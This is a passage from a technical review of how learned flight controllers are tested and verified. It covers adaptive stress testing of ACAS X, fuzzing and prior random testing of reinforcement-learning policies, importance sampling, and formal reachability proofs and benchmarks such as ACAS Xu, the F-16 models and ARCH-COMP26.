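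Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower requirement or give up trying to demonstrate the higher one by experiment. Their arithmetic is still correct, but they allow an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than real time. They thought this exception irrelevant to flight control, where the software needs new inputs at least ten times a second, but simulation has since made it relevant. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time on 10,000 processors would complete 10¹⁰ hours of flight in about six weeks. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the computation further. However, these methods would give a failure rate for the simulated aircraft. To apply it to the real one, the tester would need to know that the simulator understates the failure probability by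 less than one in a billion, which no one can measure.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His view is compatible with Butler and Finelli, whose objection concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Many drones have much looser requirements, and a few thousand well-chosen runs may be enough for those.

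Bayesian methods can also take account of other evidence, such as a proof that covers part of the controller. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes conservative Bayesian inference for this, but acknowledges that it does not solve every problem of extreme reliability. For example, under the formula above, an assessor with a requirement of 10⁻⁹, a target of 10⁻¹⁰ and 90 per cent initial confidence in the target still needs 830 million clean runs to reach 95 per cent confidence. With any feasible number of runs, the final confidence is practically the same as the initial confidence, so it rests almost entirely on the proof or design argument behind the prior.

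A more promising reply is to make a smaller claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator deploys in stages and at each stage claims only that the system will get through a limited period without failure. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m flights all succeed after n flights without failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 100 flights, that chance is 91 per cent after 1,000 flights without failure and 99 per cent after 10,000. The operator can keep the fleet small while the evidence is weak and enlarge it as the record grows. This works for a delivery drone that makes many similar flights and whose early failures do little harm, but not for an airliner, where the first failure is the accident that testing was meant to prevent, or for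 an interceptor that may never fly often enough to build up a record.

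## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

A controller that fails once in 100,000 rollouts has a 97 per cent chance of completing 3,000 random tests without a failure. Testers therefore have to search for such failures to see them and correct their causes. They can estimate how often the failures happen with importance sampling, which often needs far fewer runs than ordinary sampling.

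Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three goals in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Falsification looks for any condition or sequence of disturbances that makes the system break a requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances. Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failures. A search that finds a thousand failures achieves the first goal but doesn't measure the failure rate, because the search selected the conditions.

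### Using near misses to guide the search

Falsification usually minimises a robustness score, such as the margin ρ used above to map the failure boundary. The tester runs the controller, calculates the margin, changes the disturbance and runs the controller again. If a gust two seconds into a turn leaves a margin of 0.30 and the same gust at three seconds leaves 0.12, the tester might try four seconds next. The search succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

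General-purpose optimisers can search for failures. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse result so that it does not get stuck in the first local minimum it finds. Another approach grows a tree of partial trajectories towards randomly chosen states. It needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when a state combines angles, speeds and software modes.

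The score must change before the controller fails so that the optimiser can use it to search for failures. The training reward is often a poor choice because it may change too little. In the fixed-wing studies described above, the position reward was almost flat beyond an error of 10 metres, so it could hardly guide a search towards a limit of 25 metres. A score based on the path error as a fraction of the limit would keep rising as the error grew.

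Even with a good score, falsification tends to return the most violent disturbance the tester allows. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so a developer learns little from it. The method therefore searches for the most likely failure instead of the worst one.

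### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning against the controller. The controller's weights stay fixed while a second learner chooses the disturbances:

1. The learner picks a disturbance x for the next time step, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft.
2. The simulator applies it, the controller responds and the vehicle moves.
3. The learner receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density in the current state s.
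4. The rollout ends at a failure or a time limit. A failure earns a fixed reward of zero or more. If there is no failure, the learner receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the rollout was from failing.
5. The learner updates its estimates of which disturbances lead to high totals, and starts another rollout.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing rollout with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose gusts are independent and standard normal, so that a gust of size x adds −x²/2 to the total, apart from a constant. Ten gusts of 1.5 in a row add −11.25, while one gust of 5 and nine calm steps add −12.5. If both sequences make the aircraft crash, the learner ranks the ten moderate gusts higher because they are about 3.5 times as likely.

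The miss penalty has to be large enough that a flight without a failure scores lower than a crash. In the same example, if the penalty were only the miss distance, a calm flight that misses failure by 8 units would score −8. That beats both crashes, so the learner would converge on calm weather instead of finding failures. Testers avoid this by multiplying the miss distance by a large factor.

Many simulators do not expose their internal state. Lee and colleagues addressed this by having the learner choose random seeds instead of disturbances. Each seed fixes the disturbance that the simulator draws, so replaying a sequence of seeds reproduces the whole rollout. The tester needs access only to the random-number generator.

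Their learner was Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the seeds it has tried as branches of a tree. At each branch point, it picks the seed with the largest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and N is the number of times it has reached that point. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it completes the rollout with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It adds new seeds slowly so that it revisits promising ones. With the settings in the aircraft tests, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches.

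### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

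The search ran 2,000 iterations from each of 100 starting positions for pairs of aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. It controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. The pilots obeyed each instruction perfectly after five seconds, or after three seconds if it replaced an earlier one. The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

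The 18 per cent came from a search for the worst outcomes from starting positions that were already dangerous, so it is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 in nearly six million random encounters simulated at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The failures were useful to the developers because they had identifiable causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In several three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three held the same climb rate as they converged. The development team already knew about this flaw, but the search found it without access to the software's internal logic.

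The ranking by likelihood is less convincing because it depends on the tester's model of disturbances. One two-aircraft failure had a probability density twelve times that of another (6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ against 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸), yet it combined a fast turn with a fast descent, which Lee and colleagues considered very unlikely in practice. They also say that sudden aggressive manoeuvres are rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots in advance.

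### Failures in one system and not another

Differential stress testing looks for cases where the system under test fails and a baseline does not. The search runs a simulator for each system in parallel with the same seeds, so the disturbances are identical until the systems behave differently, after which they may differ too. The search receives a reward when the system under test fails and an equal penalty when the baseline fails. If neither fails, the reward is higher when the miss distance is small for the system under test and large for the baseline.

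Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision. When they searched for near collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, 39 paths did. They call this reassuring because random simulations also favoured ACAS X.

However, up to ten paths come from the same start, so they are not independent. Near collisions came from 10 starts for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so the counts are only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer. The individual cases are more informative. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, and in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents this left too little time. TCAS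 sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, which brought them back together.

A manufacturer that has retrained a policy could use the same method, with the old network as the baseline. Even if the new network fails less often on average, it can fail in conditions that the old one handled, and a differential search looks for those conditions.

### A flight management system and a taxiing aircraft

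Later tests show how much the results depend on the disturbance model. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. The search chose waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A failure occurred when the length of a predicted turn disagreed with the length calculated from its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 runs:

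| Method | Failures | Run of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |
| Ordinary random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits its sampling distribution to the most promising results so far. Its count was low even though Moss and colleagues gave it an advantage, with waypoints typically 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50.

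The 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of separate faults, because once the stress test finds a failure, it tries variations to make that failure more likely. Many of the failures came from two nearly identical waypoints in a row. Developers normally check the software by exhaustively searching a database of real routes. The 5,000 runs sampled from that database for this comparison produced no failures and never came close to one. The stress test may therefore have exposed a fault that pilots would rarely trigger, though developers would still want to correct it.

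The reward used by Moss and colleagues multiplies the combined score by 100 when a run fails, so a narrow failure can score lower than a pass. A run with a log-likelihood of −200 scores −15,000 if it fails with a miss distance of −50, but −300 if it passes with a miss distance of 100. This steers the search away from narrow failures. Moss and colleagues also report that the failures they found were about 13 times as likely as those from random sampling, but the formula they give is a ratio of two log-likelihoods. When both are negative, a ratio above 1 means a less likely failure. Their figures look more like ratios of the likelihoods themselves, so the claim is plausible but needs checking.

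*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a neural network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using camera images. The network was trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), but the same test would work for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In 400 ordinary simulations with different clouds, times and starting positions, the aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds.

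The search disturbed the images, but even at the 8 × 16 resolution used here, an image has too many pixels for a tree search to change individually. Julian and colleagues therefore had the search choose only whether to push the steering left or right and δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A verification tool then calculated the pixel changes within that limit that caused the largest steering error in the chosen direction. A deviation of more than 10 metres counted as a failure.

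With two choices per step, the search forced the aircraft off the taxiway at δ = 0.028 but not at 0.027. At 0.035, a constant push to the left was not enough, but the search succeeded by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left, a sequence that a tester would probably not think of. The search also showed why the failures happened. The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. The same disturbances left the aircraft on the taxiway when it began from points where it crossed on a dash.

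There is little basis for calling these failures likely. The likelihood model depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so it gives a calculated pattern the same probability density as random noise of equal size. When Julian and colleagues replaced the tool with the best of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with δ at 0.035, the aircraft never moved more than 5 metres from the centreline. The weakness in the gaps is real, but the study does not show how often puddles or skid marks would expose it.

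### Several adversaries at once

Guo, Brittain and Wei's *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* extended stress testing to a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by advising them to speed up or slow down. Each test involved 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. Most followed the system's advice, but up to five were adversaries that shared one trained network and were rewarded for getting close to other aircraft.

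With one trained adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft per test came into conflict with another aircraft, compared with 1.20 when the adversary changed speed at random. The averages were 3.89 and 2.12 with two adversaries, and 5.30 and 5.20 with five. With five adversaries, random speed changes caused nearly as many conflicts as a trained attack, so random tests may be good enough in such crowded conditions.

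Guo and colleagues also varied the speed limits of the aircraft while every aircraft followed the learned system. A search that adjusted both the minimum and maximum speed found a setting with 5.40 failed aircraft per test, compared with 2.60 for random settings. That is as many failures as five adversaries caused.

Their adversaries' reward contains no likelihood term, so the method is closer to falsification than to the original form of stress testing. The ship study by Sitorus and colleagues deals with plausibility by penalising abrupt course changes. It also uses an adversary network with memory, because only part of the state is observable in simulators assembled from several suppliers' models. They report that the trained adversary could be adapted to another version of the collision avoidance software, which would reduce the effort of testing each update.

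### Searching when the policy almost never fails

Fuzzing tests software by generating many altered inputs and keeping those that seem to bring the program closer to an error. Fuzzers for reinforcement learning usually treat a low reward as a sign that an input is closer to causing a failure, which works badly for a policy that earns a high reward nearly everywhere.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compared two fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, with other methods on policies that had failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Among the other methods, QD is an evolutionary search for failures with varied behaviour, and G-Model trains a generative model to produce test cases. The paper's own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), ignores the reward, spreads its tests as evenly as possible and starts where a person expects the task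 to be hardest.

PRT places each new test far from the existing ones. If a factor runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value will be close to 1. That end of the range is 0.3 from the nearest tested value, while the best interior point, 0.5, is only 0.2 away. This rule favours the edges of the range, where control tasks are often hardest. If the tester expects trouble in the middle, PRT prioritises that region instead.

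The four tasks were to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a car out of a valley and keep a two-legged robot walking. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Pole | Lander | Car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
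| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random sampling. It was also the fastest method on every task. On the pole task it took 1.85 seconds, compared with 15 for random testing and 466 for MDPFuzz. Its advantage over the other methods was least certain on the walking robot, where the differences from CureFuzz and QD could easily be due to chance.

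Reward can be useless as a guide to finding failures. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so a fuzzer cannot use reward to distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one. In the car task, by contrast, low rewards surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after only 96 tests. PRT did worse there because its users expected failures at the middle of the valley, but most were some distance to the right.

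The figure of 96 overstates MDPFuzz's performance. Both fuzzers began with 2,000 passing runs, which the counts appear to leave out. On the car task, 2,000 random runs have a 67 per cent chance of including a failure, so a tester would probably have found one before starting the fuzzer.

A tester who wants many failures may still prefer a more aggressive method such as QD, which finds one failure and then collects many more by concentrating on variations of it. But QD's tests were much less varied than those of PRT, which had the highest diversity score on all four tasks. QD also missed a separate group of failures at one edge of the pole task's range. Lin and colleagues did not include adaptive stress testing, so their comparison cannot show which of the two approaches is better.

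Their method chooses only the starting condition, and they ran every test with one fixed random seed, so it could not find a failure that depends on a particular sequence of gusts. For an aircraft, it would be reasonable to use a PRT-style search for start states and fixed faults, and stress testing for disturbances that change during flight. Nobody has yet shown that the results on these simple tasks carry over to flight control.

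### Importance sampling with a worked example

To estimate a failure probability, the tester must know how likely each test condition was to be chosen. Importance sampling draws conditions from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the test condition's true density to its density under q. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

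Suppose a single disturbance x, such as the strength of a crosswind gust, is standard normal, and the controller fails whenever x is above 4. The true failure probability p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. With ordinary sampling, an estimate of p from N runs has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(Np)). Reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about 3.2 million runs, which would yield only about 100 failures.

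Now let the tester draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4, still with a standard deviation of 1. About half of the runs fail. The weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

Five draws might be 3.2, 3.9, 4.2, 4.6 and 5.1. The first two pass and count as zero. The other three have weights of 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The sum of these weights divided by five is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is already close to the true value, though partly by luck.

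The number of runs needed depends on how much the weights vary. The average squared weight, with passes counted as zero, is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. This is 5.51 times the square of the failure probability, so the relative error after N runs is √(4.51/N), which falls to 10 per cent at about 450 runs. At one hour of computing per run, the tester would need 19 days instead of 360 years.

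A real flight has many disturbances, and shifting the wrong ones can greatly increase the number of runs needed. If the tester also shifts 20 independent gusts that have no effect on failure by 0.5 each, every gust multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.25. Together they raise the required number of runs from 450 to about 82,000. The tester therefore needs to know which disturbances cause the failures, and a stress test can help identify them.

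### How an adaptive method can report too low a probability

Unlike in the example, the tester usually doesn't know where the failures are. Adaptive methods such as the cross-entropy method therefore look for a good sampling distribution. They draw a batch of conditions, keep those with the smallest margins, fit a new distribution to them and repeat until many runs fail.

Suppose the aircraft also fails in gusts from the left, when x is below −3.5. The margin shrinks steadily as gusts from the right strengthen, but gusts from the left barely affect it until the rudder reaches its stop at −3.5 and the aircraft suddenly loses control. The first batch will probably contain no gust below −3.5, so gusts from the right will have the smallest margins and the method will move its distribution towards 4.

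It then estimates a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than an eighth of the true value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The chance that a draw centred on 4 falls below −3.5 is about 3 in 10¹⁴, so further runs will not reveal the mistake. The calculated relative error will still be about 10 per cent after 450 runs, because it depends only on the variation among the sampled failures.

Moss and colleagues ran into the first part of this problem when their cross-entropy search got stuck in one region. They were not estimating a total failure probability, so their results do not show how large an error getting stuck would have caused.

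If a separate search has already found both kinds of failure, the tester can correct the problem by drawing half of the runs around 4 and half around −3.5. About 680 runs then give 10 per cent accuracy for the total failure probability. Broad falsification is therefore worth doing before importance sampling, and it should start from several places and reward variety in the failures it finds.

A modest number of ordinary random runs can also check the estimate. In 12,000 runs, the biased estimate predicts an average of 0.4 failures, whereas the true rate would produce about three. If three failures occur and all involve gusts from the left, the tester knows what the adaptive method missed. This check becomes impractical when the missed failures are extremely rare.

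### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search of ACAS X found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that in each case, either no near collision was reachable from that start or the search missed it. Monte Carlo tree search approaches the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but this guarantees nothing about the result after 2,000 iterations.

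A search that finds no failures can be badly misleading. In 19 of 20 attempts on the car task, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure, although random testing found one after about 2,200 tests on average. G-Model concentrated its tests in the wrong part of the range, so running more of them hardly helped.

A finite exploration that finds no failure does not show that a system is safe unless it covers every possible case, although Sitorus and colleagues write that such a system is deemed safe. Only a proof can rule out every failure within a set of conditions. The zero-failure bounds described above do not apply to a search, because each run in a search depends on earlier ones. To get such a bound, a tester has to set aside part of the budget for random runs and calculate the bound from those alone.

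A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that the controller is safe if the same method has found known failures. The tester can run it on an earlier version of the controller with a documented fault, or plant a fault deliberately, and count how often the search finds it within the same budget. If it succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, it would probably have found a similar fault in the new controller. This is only weak evidence that it would find a different kind of failure, such as one that needs three disturbances in a particular order.

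The conclusion should also apply only to the conditions searched. Julian and colleagues found no failure at δ = 0.027, but that search started near the centre of the taxiway at a single position along it. At higher values of δ, whether the aircraft left the taxiway depended on where it met the gaps in the centreline. A useful report of a search that finds no failure states the starting conditions, the permitted disturbances, the number of rollouts and the smallest margin reached. A smallest margin of 0.02 after a long search suggests that a slightly stronger disturbance would cause a failure. A value of 0.4 is more reassuring, provided the margin does not drop suddenly.

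## Proving limits with formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every condition in a set, including those that a search would miss. The tester specifies a set of start states, a model of the vehicle, bounds on the disturbances and a failure condition, and a program tries to prove that no rollout within those bounds can fail. A proof covers infinitely many rollouts, but only of the model, so its value depends on how well the model describes the vehicle.

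A verification program returns one of three results: verified, falsified (with a rollout that fails) or unknown. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a controller nobody can certify may still be safe. Some unknown results are unavoidable because, for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system reaches an unsafe state.

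### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose a tester wants to prove that the output of a small network never exceeds 1.5. The network has two hidden units and one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1. Its output is y = relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This equals the absolute value of x, so y ranges from 0 to 1 and the claim is true.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. Since x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2, so the program cannot prove the claim. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the calculation does not keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same x.

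The result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. An upper end below 1.5 would have proved the claim, but the upper end is 2, so the claim could still be true or false.

Splitting the input range at 0 tightens the bound. For x between −1 and 0, relu(x) is exactly 0 and the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range, so the two halves together prove the claim. The position of the split matters because if the program splits at 0.6, the larger piece still has an upper bound of 1.6 and needs another split.

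Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these lines, x cancels and the upper bound on relu(x) + relu(−x) is exactly 1. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that the best verifiers for single networks combine such linear bounds with splitting. They split either the input range or a particular unit into its on and off cases. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

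### Reachable sets over a whole flight

A bound on one command is not enough to prove that a flight is safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Existing tools can check this rule without a model of the robot's motion. But a car may already be travelling too fast when it first detects the obstacle, and then no command can prevent the crash. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods deal with more than one step.

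To verify a flight, the program computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the vehicle can reach from the given starting states. It bounds the commands the policy can issue anywhere in the starting set, applies them to the vehicle model, encloses the resulting states in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats the calculation from that shape. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that number of steps. If one set fits inside the set before it, the vehicle can never leave that earlier set, so the proof extends to all later times.

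The errors build up because each over-approximation is the starting point for the next. Suppose an aircraft's pitch deviates from the intended angle by x, which is between −1° and 1°, and each command u = −0.5x changes the deviation to x + u, half its previous value. After ten steps the true deviation is at most 0.001°. Plain interval arithmetic gives a command between −0.5° and 0.5° and a next deviation between −1.5° and 1.5°, because it includes the case where the correction for +1° is applied at −1°. After ten steps the computed range is ±58°, although the deviation shrinks in every simulated flight.

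Linear bounds avoid most of this growth by keeping the relation between u and x. For a real network they leave a gap, say 0.05° on either side of −0.5x. Each command then changes the computed half-width from r to 0.5r + 0.05°, and it settles at 0.1°. If each command removed only 1 per cent of the deviation, the same gap would let the half-width grow towards 5°. Controllers that issue many small corrections per second can therefore be harder to verify than slower ones.

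### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Another approach is to find a function whose value changes in a known direction at every step, so that checking a single step covers the whole future. Let F(x) be the state one step after x, with both the policy and the vehicle included, and let the target state be 0. A Lyapunov function V on a region D satisfies two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D;
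- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in D except 0.

V acts like stored energy that the controller always drains. If F and V are continuous and the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is closed, bounded and entirely inside D, every flight that starts in that set stays there and converges to the target. A flight that starts elsewhere in D has no such guarantee, because the vehicle might leave D while V is still falling. In continuous time, the second condition is that V has a negative rate of change along the motion.

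A barrier certificate B is for proving that the vehicle avoids unsafe states, whether or not it reaches a target. It has three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted start;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

In the pitch example, F(x) = 0.5x. The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. If deviations above 2° are unsafe, B(x) = x² − 2 is a barrier certificate. B is negative for every start within 1° and positive for every unsafe state, and halving x cannot change B from negative to positive.

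Such functions are difficult to find by hand for a learned policy, so researchers often train a second network to act as V or B. Training penalises violations of the conditions only at sampled states, so it can't prove that the conditions hold throughout D. A verifier therefore treats the policy, the vehicle model and the certificate as one function and searches D for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. The certificate is valid once the verifier proves that no such state exists.

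The check is hardest near the target. In the pitch example, V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is only 0.000075 at a deviation of 0.01°, so a verifier that over-approximates by 0.0001 cannot confirm the decrease. Researchers usually exclude a small region around the target and prove only that the vehicle reaches that region. Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates shift the work of verification to the certificate, which is itself a network that needs checking.

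### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Its neural networks have become a standard test for verification tools, but they were not trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers computed a large table of advisories by dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes through a probabilistic model of the encounter. They then trained 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units, to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

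Most proofs about these networks concern single commands, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft nearly collide, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

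Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could find the advisory for each grid cell by running the network. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces and worked backwards from each one. For each advisory, they calculated exactly which states one second earlier could have led there, and kept those in which the network would have issued that advisory. They continued until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on.

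They usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original, unrounded networks failed from the same starting points. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. These failures are more serious because they occurred under ideal assumptions, with no noise, delay or evasive intruder.

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the protected aircraft limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and using the original networks, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

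The successful proof covers the rounded system, so it applies to the networks only if engineers also install the rounding step. It also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, which would make the proof harder.

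In their comparison, the backward search found near collisions that random simulation missed. For encounters at equal altitude, random simulation found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million runs. Across 150 million runs, the fastest protected aircraft in a near collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision at 882. A tester with only the simulations might have concluded that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe.

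The related VerticalCAS networks issue climb and descent advisories. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divided their inputs into 3.65 million cells and used 175 processor-hours to find which advisories were possible in each. It then proved that no collision occurs if the aircraft's accelerations stay within the assumed limits.

### The F-16 benchmarks

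Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, published a much more detailed aircraft model as a challenge to the field. It has three levels:

- engine control, with 2 variables, where the aircraft must come within 5 per cent of a target speed in 60 seconds;
- pitch and altitude control, with 7 variables, where the load must stay between −2 and 9 g;
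- recovery from a dive, with 16 variables, where the aircraft must stay above the ground.

The controllers are conventional, so the difficulty comes from the aircraft model. Its aerodynamic forces come from wind-tunnel tables, its engine behaves differently above 70 per cent throttle, and its air temperature stops falling at about 36,000 feet. Many verification methods approximate the motion with smooth polynomials, which fit badly at the kinks these features create. Heidlauf and colleagues also supply a smooth version of the tables, but a proof that uses it applies to the smoothed model. Some of their test cases vary the aerodynamic coefficients by 40 per cent or more, partly because the coefficients depend on what the aircraft carries.

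The problems were published without proofs. Later studies have used the dive recovery to look for failures. *BEACON* (2024) used it for falsification, and *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) added a small neural network because the reference controller could not keep the aircraft safe over the full range of starting conditions. The recovery logic is unrelated to the system that protects real F-16s, so neither these failures nor a future proof would apply to that system.

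### The 2026 verification competition

Every year, developers run their verification tools on a shared set of systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table gives three tools' results on the vehicle benchmarks, excluding VerticalCAS and the car. Reinforcement learning produced the docking and navigation controllers.

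| Benchmark | State variables | Flight or run time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Verified, 5 s | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Falsified, 7 s | Falsified, 6 s | Falsified, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 58 min | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |
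| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | Verified, 2 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 8 s |

The quadrotor result is impressive because it covers starting positions and velocities that vary by 0.4 in either direction on every axis. But all the starting angles and rotation rates are zero, so the proof does not cover a quadrotor that starts tilted. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the original set by volume. The "airplane" has a mass of 1, a gravitational acceleration of 1 and no separate aerodynamics, so it is closer to a mechanics exercise than to the F-16 model.

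The docking policy has two layers of 256 units and must keep the spacecraft's speed below a limit that falls as it approaches the other spacecraft. Every simulation looks safe, but the reachable set computed by CORA grows too large to prove safety. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, though the set of starting states probably contributes as well. At the corner of that set nearest the other spacecraft, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2 per cent is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach's developers used it to verify the controller after halving the range of starting velocities.

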